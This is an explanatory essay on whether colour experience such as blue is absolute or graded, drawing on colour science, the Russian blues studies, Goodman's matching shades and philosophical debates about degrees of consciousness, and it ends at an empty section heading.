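# Whether the experience of blue is absolute or graded, and what that means for computational accounts of experience

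## What does it mean to ask whether the experience of blue is absolute or graded?

A phenomenal quality is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the look of a blue sky, the smell of a skunk, or the pain of a stubbed toe. Philosophers call such a quality a quale (plural qualia), a word that Charles Sanders Peirce introduced to philosophy in 1866. In addition to sensory qualities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* lists bodily feelings such as hunger and dizziness, emotions such as grief and delight, and moods such as boredom. Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts have a quality of their own.

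The word "qualia" also has narrower senses, in which qualia are by definition non-physical, impossible to describe, or known to their owner without any chance of error. Philosophers who deny that qualia exist often have one of these senses in mind, and may well agree that there is something it is like to see blue. The question about blue requires only the broad sense.

On the computational account, a system has an experience because it carries out the right computation, regardless of what the system is made of. This is a form of functionalism, which holds that what makes something a pain, or any other mental state, is the part it plays in a larger system. A functionalist definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes pain as the state that results from a cut or a burn, produces the belief that something is wrong and a desire for relief, and leads to groans and withdrawal.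 This definition doesn't mention nerve cells, so a creature with a different chemistry could be in pain, and so could a computer, if something inside it played that part. Rapaport writes in *A Role for Qualia* that computational theories of consciousness are functional in their abstract form, which is an algorithm, and that computers physically carry out the algorithm.

"The right computation" can mean more than the right outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two computers that both return the product of any two numbers but run quite different programs. A computational account therefore has to specify how closely the inner steps of two systems must match for them to share an experience. On such an account, what the systems are made of makes no further difference.

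The best-known objections to this view rely on imagined cases. In one, by the philosopher Ned Block, millions of people with handheld radios each do the job of a single neuron, and together they operate a robot body as a brain would. Many readers find it hard to believe that anything in this arrangement feels pain when the robot bumps its head. The arguments about blue instead start from a claim about the structure of experience, either that it is all-or-nothing or that it varies by degrees, and lead to the conclusion that certain machines could not have anything with that structure.

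### Blue is there or it is not

Mitchell Porter's essay *Consciousness*, online by February 2010, states the all-or-nothing intuition bluntly. Porter was criticising people who, when asked about colour, instead discuss colour words, the light that surfaces reflect, or the way the brain sorts objects by colour. He argued that the light cannot be what matters, since a person can see blue without any blue light if the right nerves fire, and that explaining why someone says "blue" comes closer but still leaves out the colour. Porter wrote, "either you say that blueness is there, or it is not there". He reasoned that if it is there, even if only in experience, then something is blue, yet standard physics describes the brain as nothing but particles in changing arrangements.

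Comparing blue with a quantity makes the thought stronger. A quantity can always be a little more or a little less. If a room warms by a tenth of a degree, or one firing neuron is added to a thousand, the result is the same sort of thing in a different amount. Blue does not seem to appear by such steps. Someone who has only ever seen greys gets no closer to blue by seeing slightly lighter greys, and when blue does appear, however pale or brief, it is fully present. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) states the matching thought about consciousness as a whole, "Even a dim light is a light", and then argues against it. If a computation is only a set of quantities that change according to rules, it is hard to see at what point the changes would amount to blue.

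Most people probably feel this intuition strongly when they consider a vivid colour. But "absolute" (or "all-or-nothing") has several meanings here.

### Five questions in one word

| Question | The "absolute" answer | The contrary answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence:** does an experience, or a given quality, occur at all? | It occurs or it does not | In some cases there is no fact either way |
| **Exactness:** does an experience that occurs have one fully specific character? | Always | Some experiences have only a rough character |
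| **Intensity:** how strong is the quality? | It has only one strength | It can be stronger or weaker |
| **Mixture:** can two qualities combine in one experience? | Each shuts the other out | They can blend, or occur side by side |
| **Intrinsic character:** what is the quality in itself? | It has a nature apart from its relations to other qualities | Its nature consists in those relations |

A person watches the sky at dusk. As the light fades over half an hour, the patch overhead turns from green-blue to blue, then gradually loses its colour until it looks grey.

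The watcher is awake and looking throughout, so some experience is present the whole time. The experience of blue, however, is plainly there in the middle of the half-hour and plainly gone by the end. Anyone who thinks that presence is all-or-nothing must say that the blue disappeared at an exact moment, even if the watcher doesn't know when. But the blue may have been growing weaker for ten minutes before then. Presence can be absolute while intensity is graded, just as a tank can drain slowly and still be empty from a definite time onwards.

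The question of exactness is whether, at the instant the watcher glances up, the patch looks one exact shade or only somewhere in the region of blue. Porter defends exactness in a forum comment, *qualia ... are non-binary*, using an analogy from physics. He thinks one may say that an unmeasured electron has a particular position, several positions, or none, but that it makes no sense to say it has a position without having a particular one. Likewise, he argues, a quale is "always a particular quale", even if the person having it overlooks the details.

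The watcher's inability to pick out the shade from a paint chart the next day is no objection to Porter. Someone who looks at a rose of a very specific red, call it red-17, knows what that red is like while it is in view. Shown red-17 and red-18 afterwards, the same person cannot reliably say which one matched the rose. This example, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that memory is less precise than sight, so the sight could still have been exact.

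Experiences that seem unspecific while they last are more awkward for the view that experience is exact. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles, or see print at the edge of vision without seeing which words it forms. Schwitzgebel uses these examples to distinguish whether an experience is exact from whether it is present. Picturing the hen definitely feels like something, so the experience is fully present, even though its content is indefinite. A defender of exactness can accept this and reply that the image still feels exactly the way it feels. That may be right, but it is not obvious how anyone could check it by introspection.

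Exactness does not rule out gradual change either. Porter allows that experiences may form a continuum, so long as each point on it is a definite experience and matches definite physical states. The sky at dusk could then pass through a continuous series of exact shades.

At the start of the half-hour, the patch is green-blue, which raises the question of mixture. That look may contain some green and some blue, or it may be a colour in its own right that only resembles green and blue. People who agree that the look is present and exact can still disagree about this. Qualities can also occur side by side without either becoming less definite, as when the sky is green-blue near the horizon and blue overhead. The same question arises for feelings when sadness and pleasure seem to come together at a farewell.

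When the question is about intrinsic character, "absolute" means "not relative" rather than "not graded". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with mass and weight. An object's mass depends only on the object itself, but its weight also depends on gravity, so mass is intrinsic and weight is relational. For the blue of the sky, the question is whether it has a nature of its own or just consists in relations such as resembling violet more than yellow. The taste of beer raises a similar question, because people often have to learn to like it. If the drinker's new attitude changes the taste itself, then the taste was never independent of its relations to the drinker's other states.

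Mass is intrinsic but also graded, since one stone can have slightly more of it than another. Being someone's sister is relational, yet it does not come in amounts. A proof that blue is intrinsic would therefore not settle whether it is all-or-nothing. Such a proof would still matter a great deal to computational accounts, because functionalists define a state by its relations to causes, behaviour and other states, and no such definition could capture an intrinsic quality.

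### Degrees and borderline cases

"Graded" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a property comes in degrees, so that one thing may have more of it than another. Adjectives for such properties are gradable. Lee and Mankowitz explain in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that gradable adjectives accept expressions like "more" and "slightly". "Graded" can also mean that a property has borderline cases, in which there is no fact about whether the description applies.

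Length comes in degrees but is always definite. A plank has some exact length, so it is either longer than a metre or not. Baldness, by contrast, has borderline cases. In a row of men running from a full head of hair to none, each with one hair fewer than the man before, no one man seems to be the first bald one. Philosophers call such a row a sorites series. Schwitzgebel describes baldness as a categorical property with a graded basis: the number and thickness of the hairs vary smoothly, but a man is either bald, not bald, or a borderline case.

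Many everyday properties have both degrees and borderline cases, but a property can have one without the other. People can have more or less money, yet there is a sharp line between having some and having none (setting aside oddities Schwitzgebel mentions, such as a last dollar on its way to a creditor). Having a brain, by contrast, allows borderline cases but not degrees. A dog does not have a brain to a higher degree than a frog does, but there may be no fact about whether some simple creature's knot of nerves is a brain. Being exactly equal to four has neither degrees nor borderline cases, since a three followed by any finite number of nines after the decimal point is still not four.

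Like "bald", "blue" has borderline cases. Schwitzgebel's example is a turquoise that is kind of blue and kind of green, which is roughly where the watcher's sky begins. The watcher's experience need not be borderline as well. As Porter says in *Consciousness*, the individual shades exist however people group them, and a borderline case of blue can be a clear case of turquoise. Someone who denies that the presence of colour is all-or-nothing needs a much stranger case, in which there is no fact about whether the watcher is experiencing any colour, perhaps in the last seconds before the patch turns grey.

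The same comparison shows that Porter's wording proves little by itself. "Either he is bald or he is not" sounds as compelling as the remark about blueness, yet hardly anyone infers from it that a single hair makes the difference. To conclude that blue has a sharp boundary, one needs the further claim that experience is unlike baldness. Porter makes that claim openly in *qualia ... are non-binary*, where he holds that nothing in reality is vague in itself and that conscious states are part of reality in the same sense as the states physicists describe.

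### Two opposed arguments

Two arguments against machine experience start from these descriptions, and their premises seem opposed at first. Porter argues that experience is all-or-nothing, while the physical conditions for being in a computational state have no sharp boundary, so having an experience cannot consist in being in such a state. The philosophers Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley start from experience that varies by degrees, as when a pain sharpens or a sound grows louder, and argue that a digital computer may be unable to have it.

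Their argument depends on the difference between two ways of representing a magnitude. In analog representation, one magnitude rises and falls with the one it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does with the temperature. Digital representation uses a string of digits, and the string for 90 is no bigger than the string for 10. So the argument from graded experience, if it works, counts against digital machines but may not count against analog ones. The argument from all-or-nothing experience threatens any account that identifies experiences with computational states without sharp boundaries.

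The two starting points are consistent. Porter needs the presence and exactness of an experience to be absolute, while Arvan and Maley need its intensity to be graded. A toothache that is definitely there, has an exact character at every moment and gets steadily worse would meet both requirements. To reach a conclusion about computers, each argument needs another premise. Porter must add that an experience cannot be more definite than the computation that produces it, and Arvan and Maley must add that an experience that varies smoothly needs something physical that varies with it.

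## Can an experience be more or less blue?

People easily judge some blues to be bluer than others. A clear noon sky is bluer than a hazy one, and a cornflower is bluer than a turquoise tile. The hazy sky is less blue because it is paler, and the tile because it looks partly green. Colour scientists separate these differences by describing every colour along three dimensions.

Blue differs from green, yellow and red in hue. Saturation is the strength of the hue, low in a greyish blue and high in a vivid one. Brightness is how much light a colour seems to give off. For surfaces, the matching term is lightness, which runs from black to white. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used map called CIELAB, which arranges colours around a vertical axis. Height on the map gives lightness, distance from the axis gives chroma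 (a measure of colourfulness closely related to saturation), and the angle around the axis gives hue. Greys lie on the axis, where chroma is zero and there is no hue.

Lightness and chroma run from less to more, but hue runs in a circle, so a hue at 270 degrees isn't "more" of anything than a hue at 160 degrees. To call one hue bluer than another, a person needs a landmark, a point on the circle that counts as blue. The bluer hue is the one nearer to that point.

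### Blue without a trace of green

Ewald Hering, a 19th-century physiologist, thought that four such landmarks exist. Unique blue has no trace of green or red, and there is also a unique green, yellow and red. Every other hue is binary, meaning it resembles two of the four. Orange looks reddish and yellowish, and turquoise looks bluish and greenish. Hering also noticed that some pairs do not seem to combine. People can easily picture a yellowish red, but not a greenish red or a yellowish blue. He explained this by opponent processes in the visual system, one signaling either red or green and another signaling either blue or yellow.

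"Unique" describes only the hue. A unique blue can be dark or light, pale or vivid, as *A neural signature of the unique hues* (2017) points out.

A mixed look is also different from a mixture of lights. In the experiments of *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* (2024), researchers located unique yellow by mixing red and green light until the spot looked neither reddish nor greenish. In a preliminary test, this happened on average when red made up 41.5 per cent of the mixture. A mixture of two lights can therefore look unmixed. Turquoise looks mixed even when it comes from light of a single wavelength.

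### Percentages of blue

Hue scaling turns these descriptions into numbers. In the version that *Sex and vision II* (2012) describes, participants sat in the dark for about ten minutes and then watched flashes of light, each of a single wavelength. After each flash, they stated what percentages of the hue were red, yellow, green and blue, for a total of 100. They then stated the saturation, which is the percentage of the whole sensation that was coloured. Nobody received special training. Some participants complained that it was hard to apply numbers in this way, and the experimenters told them to "just do the task". Those participants were as reliable as everyone else.

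Suppose an observer rates the hue of a turquoise flash as 55 per cent blue and 45 per cent green, and its saturation as 60 per cent. Blue then makes up 55 per cent of the hue but only 33 per cent of the whole sensation (0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33). The table compares this flash with three others. All the figures are invented.

| Flash | Blue in the hue | Green in the hue | Saturation | Blue in the whole sensation |
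|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquoise | 55% | 45% | 60% | 33% |
| Bluer turquoise | 65% | 35% | 60% | 39% |
| Paler, bluer turquoise | 75% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Very pale unique blue | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The pale blue in the last row has the bluest possible hue, yet it contains less blue than any of the turquoises. Which color is bluer therefore depends on whether "bluer" refers to hue or to the total amount of blue.

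*Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* (2026) plots the hues that observers reported against the position of each colour on a map based on signals from the eye's cone cells. The reported hue changed quickly in some regions of the map and slowly in others. The researchers used these hue-scaling data to calculate how far apart two colours had to be in each region to produce the same difference in hue. These distances resembled the pattern they had found when people matched contrasts by eye, and the pattern in the electrical responses of the visual cortex.

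This agreement makes it unlikely that observers invent their percentages. It doesn't show that 40 per cent blue is twice as much of anything as 20 per cent, and whether sensation can be measured in that sense is an old dispute. The percentages are also rough, especially in the middle of the scale, where observers' answers vary most, so a difference between 55 and 57 per cent means little.

### Are the four hues special?

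If Hering was right, the landmarks are part of how vision works. Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, defended his approach when most researchers still preferred a rival theory with three basic components. They are known for their hue cancellation experiment, in which an observer adds green light to a reddish light until the redness disappears. The amount of green light needed measures the redness. *From pictures to reality* treats this experiment and the later discovery of opponent cells in the pathway between the eye and the cortex as confirmation of Hering's model. It adds that the colour maps that best match human experience, including CIELAB, derive at least partly from the opponent model.

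More direct support comes from *A neural signature of the unique hues*, which reports a brain response that sets the unique hues apart from others. The familiarity of their names may not explain this response. The study used colours of equal lightness and saturation, which made its unique red paler than a typical red, and some people might have called it pink. An advantage for typical reds would not necessarily extend to it.

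There is considerable physiological evidence on the other side. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* (2023) explains that opponent cells compare signals from different types of cone, but the colours that isolate these comparisons only roughly match the unique hues. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (2023) reports that artificial networks with different internal designs all produced the familiar opponent curves in hue cancellation experiments, as long as the cancelling lights had the unique hues. The curves may therefore reflect the choice of lights rather than the observer's internal mechanism.

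Afterimages also used to count as evidence for Hering's theory, which predicts that a person who stares at red and then looks away will see green. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) reports that people instead described the afterimage of red as blue, of yellow as purple, of green as purple or pink, and of blue as orange or brown. These hues were close to what one would expect if the cones simply adapt to the first colour.

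The landmark hues also vary between people and conditions. In *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, nine observers' choices of unique and binary hues differed so much that together they filled much of the hue circle. *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* (2019) found that people's choices of all four unique hues shifted towards whichever nearby colours were more saturated. Training can shift unique hues too, though inconsistently. *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations* (2024) reports that practice at telling colours apart moved unique yellow towards the trained colour in one group and unique blue in another, but a shift in unique red from an earlier experiment did not recur.

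Unique yellow, however, varies little among people with very different ratios of L to M cones. *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming* (2025) links this stability to the finding that changing the colours of a person's surroundings can shift unique yellow. Vision may set reference points such as unique yellow according to the light it usually receives, which would give people in similar surroundings similar reference points.

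Most of this evidence counts against Hering's account of the mechanism. It leaves open whether orange really looks reddish and yellowish, and most people would agree that it does. Hue scaling can't settle this, because observers may use only four colour names. On present evidence, unique hues are probably real landmarks for each viewer, but their positions are partly learned.

If an experience can be more or less blue, what counts as bluer can differ between viewers. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* develops this idea for green. One light is greener than another for a viewer if it is closer to that viewer's unique green. Closeness depends partly on the viewer's sensitivity to different parts of the spectrum, so two people could rank the same two lights in opposite orders without either being mistaken. Each person's experience of blue would still come in degrees.

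### Two Russian blues

Language divides the hue circle into a few named categories, and perception might do the same. If it did, colours would look much alike within a category and change abruptly at its edge. Russian provides a good test because it has no single word for blue. Speakers call lighter blues *goluboj* and darker ones *sinij*.

In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested 21 Russian and 21 English speakers with 20 blues that ran from light to dark. Participants saw three squares on a screen and had to decide as quickly as possible which of the lower two matched the one on top. The squares stayed in view until they answered, so the task required very little memory. At the end, each participant sorted all the blues into light and dark, which established that person's boundary between the two, and the boundary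 was in nearly the same place for both groups.

When the two lower squares were similar in colour, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary and 1,288 if they fell on the same side. English speakers' averages, 900 and 914, did not differ reliably. Russian speakers lost this advantage when they silently rehearsed a string of digits during the task, but kept it when they had to remember a pattern of squares. They also showed no advantage when the colours were further apart and the task was easier.

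Even taken at face value, these results don't show that experience has steps. Russian speakers picked the correct match in 93 per cent of the difficult trials within a category, so those blues did not look the same to them. They were less accurate across the boundary, at 87 per cent, although further analysis suggested that they had not simply traded accuracy for speed. Their speed advantage across the boundary disappeared when they rehearsed digits, so it probably came from using words to decide, not from a permanent change in how the eye or brain registers blue.

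In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the task with 15 of the 20 blues and 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of four. They compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 others in Aberdeen, then tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. The standard analysis did not show faster responses at the boundary in either experiment. Martinovic and her co-authors suspect that dark pairs caused the original result. The same difference in brightness is harder to see between two dark blues on a light background. Difficult pairs slow down slow responders the most, and the Russian speakers in 2007 were the slower group overall.

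The Aberdeen experiment did find a difference in naming: Russian speakers switched between their two words for blue more sharply than the comparison group switched between "dark blue" and "light blue". Going from an even split between the two names to three-quarters agreement took 1.32 steps along the row of blues for the Russian speakers and 2.01 for the comparison group. But in Moscow, showing more of the lighter or darker blues moved the boundary between the two Russian words towards that end of the row. The boundary between light blue and green hardly moved.

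Later studies disagree. Simoncelli and Kihlstedt (2025), in *Lexical color categories in balanced proficient bilinguals*, ran a modified version with 66 speakers of French, Italian or both. Italian also has two words for blue, and the bilinguals tended to respond as the Italian speakers did. *Is Bilinguals' Color Perception Modulated by Their Active Language?* describes Lithuanian speakers in Norway who showed the category effect when they did a verbal task in Lithuanian but not in Norwegian. This fits the idea that words affect the decision, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2007 result, in which a verbal task removed the effect.

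Colour categories also seem to affect whether people notice a colour at all. Maier and Abdel Rahman tested this using the attentional blink, in which people often miss one of the targets in a rapid series. Their 28 Greek speakers, whose language also has two basic words for blue, noticed a contrast between light and dark blue more often than a similar contrast in green. A signal in their early brain activity predicted this advantage.

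The most recent work casts doubt on another well-known signal of this kind. Thierry and colleagues had found that a rare dark blue among light blues, or the reverse, produced a stronger early brain response in Greek speakers than a rare dark or light green. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2026 with 27 Russian speakers and found no reliable difference between the blues and the greens. In a further experiment with red and green, the response appeared clearly only when the two colours also differed in lightness. These results remove some evidence for steps but are weak evidence against them, because red and green look completely different, and a brain response that barely registers a change from one to the other can't reveal whether colour experience is stepped.

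Direct tests of the smallest difference people can see are more informative. If perception exaggerated differences at the edge of a category, people should be able to detect smaller differences there. The 2020 paper by Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes cites several studies that found no such improvement, even where the boundary affected how quickly people responded to larger differences. Categories may well help people react to a colour, name it or notice it, but the shades within each category still vary by degrees.

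### Patches that match their neighbours

A row of painted patches can run from blue to green in steps too small to see. Patch A can then look the same as patch B, and B the same as C, even though A and C look different. The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed series of this kind in *The Structure of Appearance*. *Nelson Goodman's qualia and the Discrete Cat Mapping* (Iommi Amunátegui, 2013) gives a numerical example in which each shade matches all the shades up to four places away. Shade 1 matches shade 5, and shade 5 matches shade 9, but shades 1 and 9 don't match because they are eight places apart.

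This is a problem for the attractive idea that a shade of experience is exactly as it looks. Taken strictly, the idea implies that two shades are the same if and only if they look the same. Shade 1 would then be the same as shade 5, and shade 5 the same as shade 9. Since two things identical to a third are identical to each other, shade 1 would be the same as shade 9. But shades 1 and 9 look different, so the strict idea also implies that they are different. This is a contradiction, so at least one of the idea's assumptions must be false.

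Goodman's framework suggests giving up the assumption that matching shades are identical. Shade 1 matches shades 1 to 5, while shade 2 matches shades 1 to 6. Someone who compares only 1 and 2 sees no difference, but the two shades differ because shade 6 matches 2 and not 1. On this view, how a shade looks still determines which shade it is, but only through its whole pattern of matches. Nobody can see that whole pattern at once, and the comparisons have to happen at different times. Goodman thought that identifying a quality at one moment with a quality at another was partly a matter of decree.

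Another reply is that shade 5 might look slightly different beside shade 1 than beside shade 9, in which case the argument wrongly treats two looks as one. Surroundings do affect how a colour looks. But if all three patches are in view together, this reply requires the middle patch to change its look as attention moves from one neighbour to the other, which is hard to verify.

The result is less puzzling if "looks the same" means only that the viewer fails to detect a difference. Experimenters usually define the smallest detectable difference by convention, such as a correct answer in 75 per cent of trials. Two differences can each fall below that limit but add up to one above it, as when two unnoticed gaps of four places in the numerical example make a noticeable gap of eight.

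This explanation fits well with Goodman's framework because both allow that people can miss small differences in experience. It rules out the strict claim but not Porter's weaker one, since he allows that people may overlook details of their own experiences. But if people can miss small differences between their own experiences, their impression that every experience is perfectly exact is poor evidence that this is so.

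Goodman's shades also show that "graded" need not mean "continuous". He worked with a finite number of shades, so two neighbouring shades can have none between them. A screen's digital colour codes also have a smallest step, and a row of the colours they produce can still run gradually from green to blue.

### Blue and one exact shade

Philosophers call a general property a determinable, and the more specific ways of having it its determinates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the example of red, which is a determinate of colour and also a determinable of scarlet. Likewise, blue is a determinate of colour, and its shades are determinates of blue.

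A determinable, or quality with more specific forms, does not always come in degrees. Rectangular and oval are specific forms, or determinates, of shape, but a rectangle has no more shape than an oval. Mass does come in degrees, because exact masses run from less to more. A quality is graded, then, if its determinates can be ordered from less to more. Saturation clearly meets this test. Hue meets it only with the help of a landmark such as unique blue. Without one, hues would be more like shapes, which can be similar or dissimilar but not greater or smaller.

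Blue comes in degrees, since one shade can be more saturated than another or nearer to unique blue. But an exact shade, with its hue, saturation and brightness all fixed, does not. A patch of a slightly different colour has a different shade, however similar, rather than the same shade to a lesser degree.

This may explain part of the feeling that colour is all-or-nothing. Someone who concentrates on the precise blue of a particular flower is thinking of something that is either there or not. But the same is true of exact quantities. Although a room can be more or less warm, it either is or isn't at exactly 21.4 degrees. So the fact that an exact shade is all-or-nothing can't show that colour differs in kind from quantity.

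An experience might also be blue without having one exact shade. Calosi (2021) distinguishes two ways a thing might have a determinable but no unique determinate. In the "gappy" case it has no determinate at all, and in the "glutty" case it has more than one. Seeing a blue coat at the edge of vision might be a gappy case, if the coat looks blue but no particular shade of blue. As with the speckled hen, a defender of exactness can reply that the look is still exact. The patch series makes that reply even harder to check by introspection, because it suggests that people can't reliably detect the finest differences even in colours they look at directly.

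## Can there be more or less experience, or only some or none?

Someone who finds a cornflower bluer than a hazy sky has an experience of each. The comparison is about what those experiences are like, and it doesn't settle whether experience itself can be greater or smaller, or whether it can be only partly there.

Philosophers discuss this as a question about phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and a creature is if there is something it is like to be that creature. The question matters for blue because a quality can occur only if some experience occurs. If at some moment there were no fact about whether a person was having any visual experience, there would also be no fact about whether they were experiencing blue.

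### Half awake

Carruthers (2020), in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, holds that a mental state is either phenomenally conscious or it isn't, and that talk of partial phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. He accepts that people can be more or less awake. A patient may be only just conscious as the anaesthetic takes effect, hearing an indistinct mumble of voices. A walker at twilight may barely make out a shape in the mist. But it is definitely like something to lie on the hospital trolley half awake or to see the vague shape.

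These examples separate whether an experience is present from two things that vary, wakefulness and the amount of detail a person takes in. William Lycan's view is similar. In *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he writes that an animal has more perceptual consciousness if it takes in more information per second, makes more distinctions or has a greater variety of senses. According to *Degrees of Consciousness* (2019), a post about his view on the blog Conscious Entities, Lycan thinks that phenomenal consciousness, by contrast, has no degrees.

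Seeing the shape in the mist might still seem to be a half-formed experience. Andrew Lee answers this kind of worry in *The Light & the Room* by comparing a vague experience to an impressionist painting, which depicts its subject imprecisely but is made of definite brushstrokes. An experience can likewise be definite even if it depicts something imprecisely, as with the speckled hen.

However, Carruthers chose moments at which someone is clearly having an experience. These show that a dim experience is still an experience, but not that nothing lies between a dim experience and none. The patient on the trolley will make the transition between the two a little later. To rule out anything in between, Carruthers relies on neuroscience rather than introspection. He accepts global workspace theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other systems, including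 those for reporting and reflective thought. He thinks that in humans this broadcast either happens or doesn't, though laboratory findings on this conflict.

His view is hard to apply to other animals. Their brains share information too, but the systems that receive it resemble human ones more in some respects and less in others. Since Carruthers thinks phenomenal consciousness doesn't come in degrees, he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious at all. In replies to readers, he extends this conclusion to infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. He argues that each person forms the concept of experience from their own case, as "a state like this one", and that the concept doesn't specify how close the likeness has to be, so any boundary would be stipulated rather than discovered.

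Eric Thomson, commenting on the post, called this a non sequitur. He argued that if cats have experiences and people can't know what those experiences are like, the sensible response is to widen the account of what people can know, not to deny that there is a fact. Carruthers answered that such objections assume experience is something beyond what science can describe from outside. He thinks no extra property enters the world when a state becomes conscious, so a researcher who knew exactly how a cat's mind works, and how it differs from a human one, would have nothing left to find out.

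Carruthers therefore gives Porter much less support than his wording suggests. Both hold that experience is either there or not, but Porter treats this as a fact about reality that physics has to accommodate, while Carruthers treats it as a fact about how adult humans apply a concept to their own states. On Carruthers's view, that concept has no definite application to most other creatures.

### More of whatever consciousness is

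A person watching fireworks has a brighter, louder and more complex experience than one resting in a dark, quiet room. By Lee's reasoning, it doesn't follow that the person watching fireworks is more conscious. One tree can be taller or older than another, or have more leaves, without being more of a tree. Likewise, experiences might differ in intensity, vividness and complexity without any of them being more of an experience.

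Lee proposes that one creature is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is. To explain what a real comparison would measure, he uses the common metaphor of consciousness as a light on inside. The light stands for subjectivity, which is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all. The illuminated room stands for phenomenal character, which is the particular way it feels to be that creature. Two creatures could be exactly alike in subjectivity while their experiences differ completely, just as two rooms with identical lamps can have different furniture. Lee thinks it natural to read "more conscious" as a comparison of subjectivity, since it is hard to see what it would mean for one way of feeling to be greater than another.

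Measuring the size of the room instead could assign a positive degree of consciousness even to a creature with no experience, because a dark room has a size too.

What it means to be more conscious depends on which theory is true. If global workspace theory is right, being conscious consists in having a workspace, and the items in it are what the mind is conscious of. A mind with more items in its workspace would then have a richer experience without being more conscious. It might be more conscious if its workspace served more systems, provided that serving more systems makes something more of a workspace. Higher-order theories say that a state is conscious because its owner is aware of being in it, so on those theories the question is whether that awareness comes in degrees. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that most theories imply degrees, but that the answer depends on which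 theory is correct.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that the idea of degrees of consciousness is incoherent, because consciousness requires a subjective point of view and a creature can't have more or less of one. In *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, Lopez (2024) compares this with the argument that consciousness comes in degrees because it requires attention, which comes in degrees. The two arguments have the same form but contradictory conclusions, so they can't both be sound.

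This form of argument is unreliable in both directions. Passing an exam requires marks, which come in degrees, but a candidate either passes or doesn't. Being a tall tree requires being a tree, which has no degrees, yet one tree can be taller than another. To argue from degrees of attention to degrees of consciousness, Lopez needs attention to be part of what consciousness is, and not just a condition for it. She supports this with experiments in which people's ratings of how clearly they saw something rise with the attention they could give it. She acknowledges that a person who reports a slight impression may have had either a faint experience of the thing or a full experience of a faint thing.

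Some philosophers object that consciousness varies in too many ways to fit on one scale. Lee replies that size, health and athleticism also vary in many ways, and still come in degrees. Suppose one person has strong lungs and a bad knee, and another has weak lungs and good knees. There may be no fact about which is healthier, but both are healthier than someone dying of pneumonia. Similarly, there might be no fact about whether a crow is more conscious than an octopus, even if both are more conscious than a snail.

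Like Goodman's shades, degrees of consciousness need not be continuous. Lopez reports Lee's example of the number of prime factors a number has. Twelve has more prime factors than seven, so the property comes in degrees, but no number can have one and a half. If consciousness were like that, it could increase in steps.

### Any amount counts

Several critics have claimed that "conscious", in the phenomenal sense, never takes modifiers like "more" or "slightly", and that it therefore makes no sense to ask which of two creatures is more conscious. Lee and Mankowitz argue instead that the word is sometimes a minimal-standard gradable adjective.

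The adjectives "tall" and "bent" illustrate this. Everyone has some height, but only people whose height exceeds a certain standard are tall, and the standard is different for toddlers and basketball players. The standard for "bent" is the lowest possible, so a rod with any bend in it is bent, but one bent rod can still be more bent than another.

Suppose that someone could measure subjectivity, and that a stone scored 0, a snail 0.1 and a person 50. If "conscious" works like "bent", anything that scores above zero is conscious, and anything with a higher score is more conscious. The stone would then not be conscious at all, the snail would be conscious without qualification, and the person would be more conscious than the snail.

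There can therefore be a sharp line between no experience and some, with any number of degrees above it. If so, Carruthers is right that it is definitely like something to be half awake, but he would be wrong to infer that nobody can be more conscious than the half-awake patient on the trolley. This might also explain why "partly conscious" sounds wrong to many people, since even a creature with a very low score fully meets the requirement for being conscious.

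One can accept all of this and avoid degrees of consciousness by describing the case differently. Lycan holds that there is something it is like to be in a mental state whenever one has any degree of awareness of it. On his description, awareness comes in degrees, and phenomenal consciousness is what a creature has when the amount of awareness isn't zero. By Lee's test, the disagreement is about whether phenomenal consciousness consists in this awareness, in which case degrees of awareness are degrees of consciousness, or only requires it, in which case they aren't.

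Lee and Mankowitz argue, against people who think the question is confused, that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. Whether consciousness itself comes in degrees is a further, metaphysical question. They discuss how their arguments bear on it, but a comparative adjective alone could not answer it. English speakers say that one person is luckier than another, for example, but this doesn't prove that people have different amounts of luck.

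The analysis also doesn't examine the bottom of the scale. "Any amount above zero" gives a sharp line only if it is always definite whether the amount is zero. A rod that looks straight, for example, has atom-sized bumps, and there may be no fact about whether these count as a bend.

The word "aware" can easily shift the subject away from experience. *Awareness by Degree* (Silva and Siscoe, 2025) argues that awareness of facts comes in degrees although knowledge doesn't. It points out that nobody can slightly know that smoking causes cancer, or know that it is raining more than they know that it is hailing, whereas "aware that" does accept expressions of degree. Nothing about experience follows from this result, because people can be aware of facts without experiencing anything. Someone who has learned the multiplication tables is aware that six times four is twenty-four even while asleep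 and unconscious. The paper rightly sets degrees of phenomenal experience aside as a separate topic.

### Where experience begins

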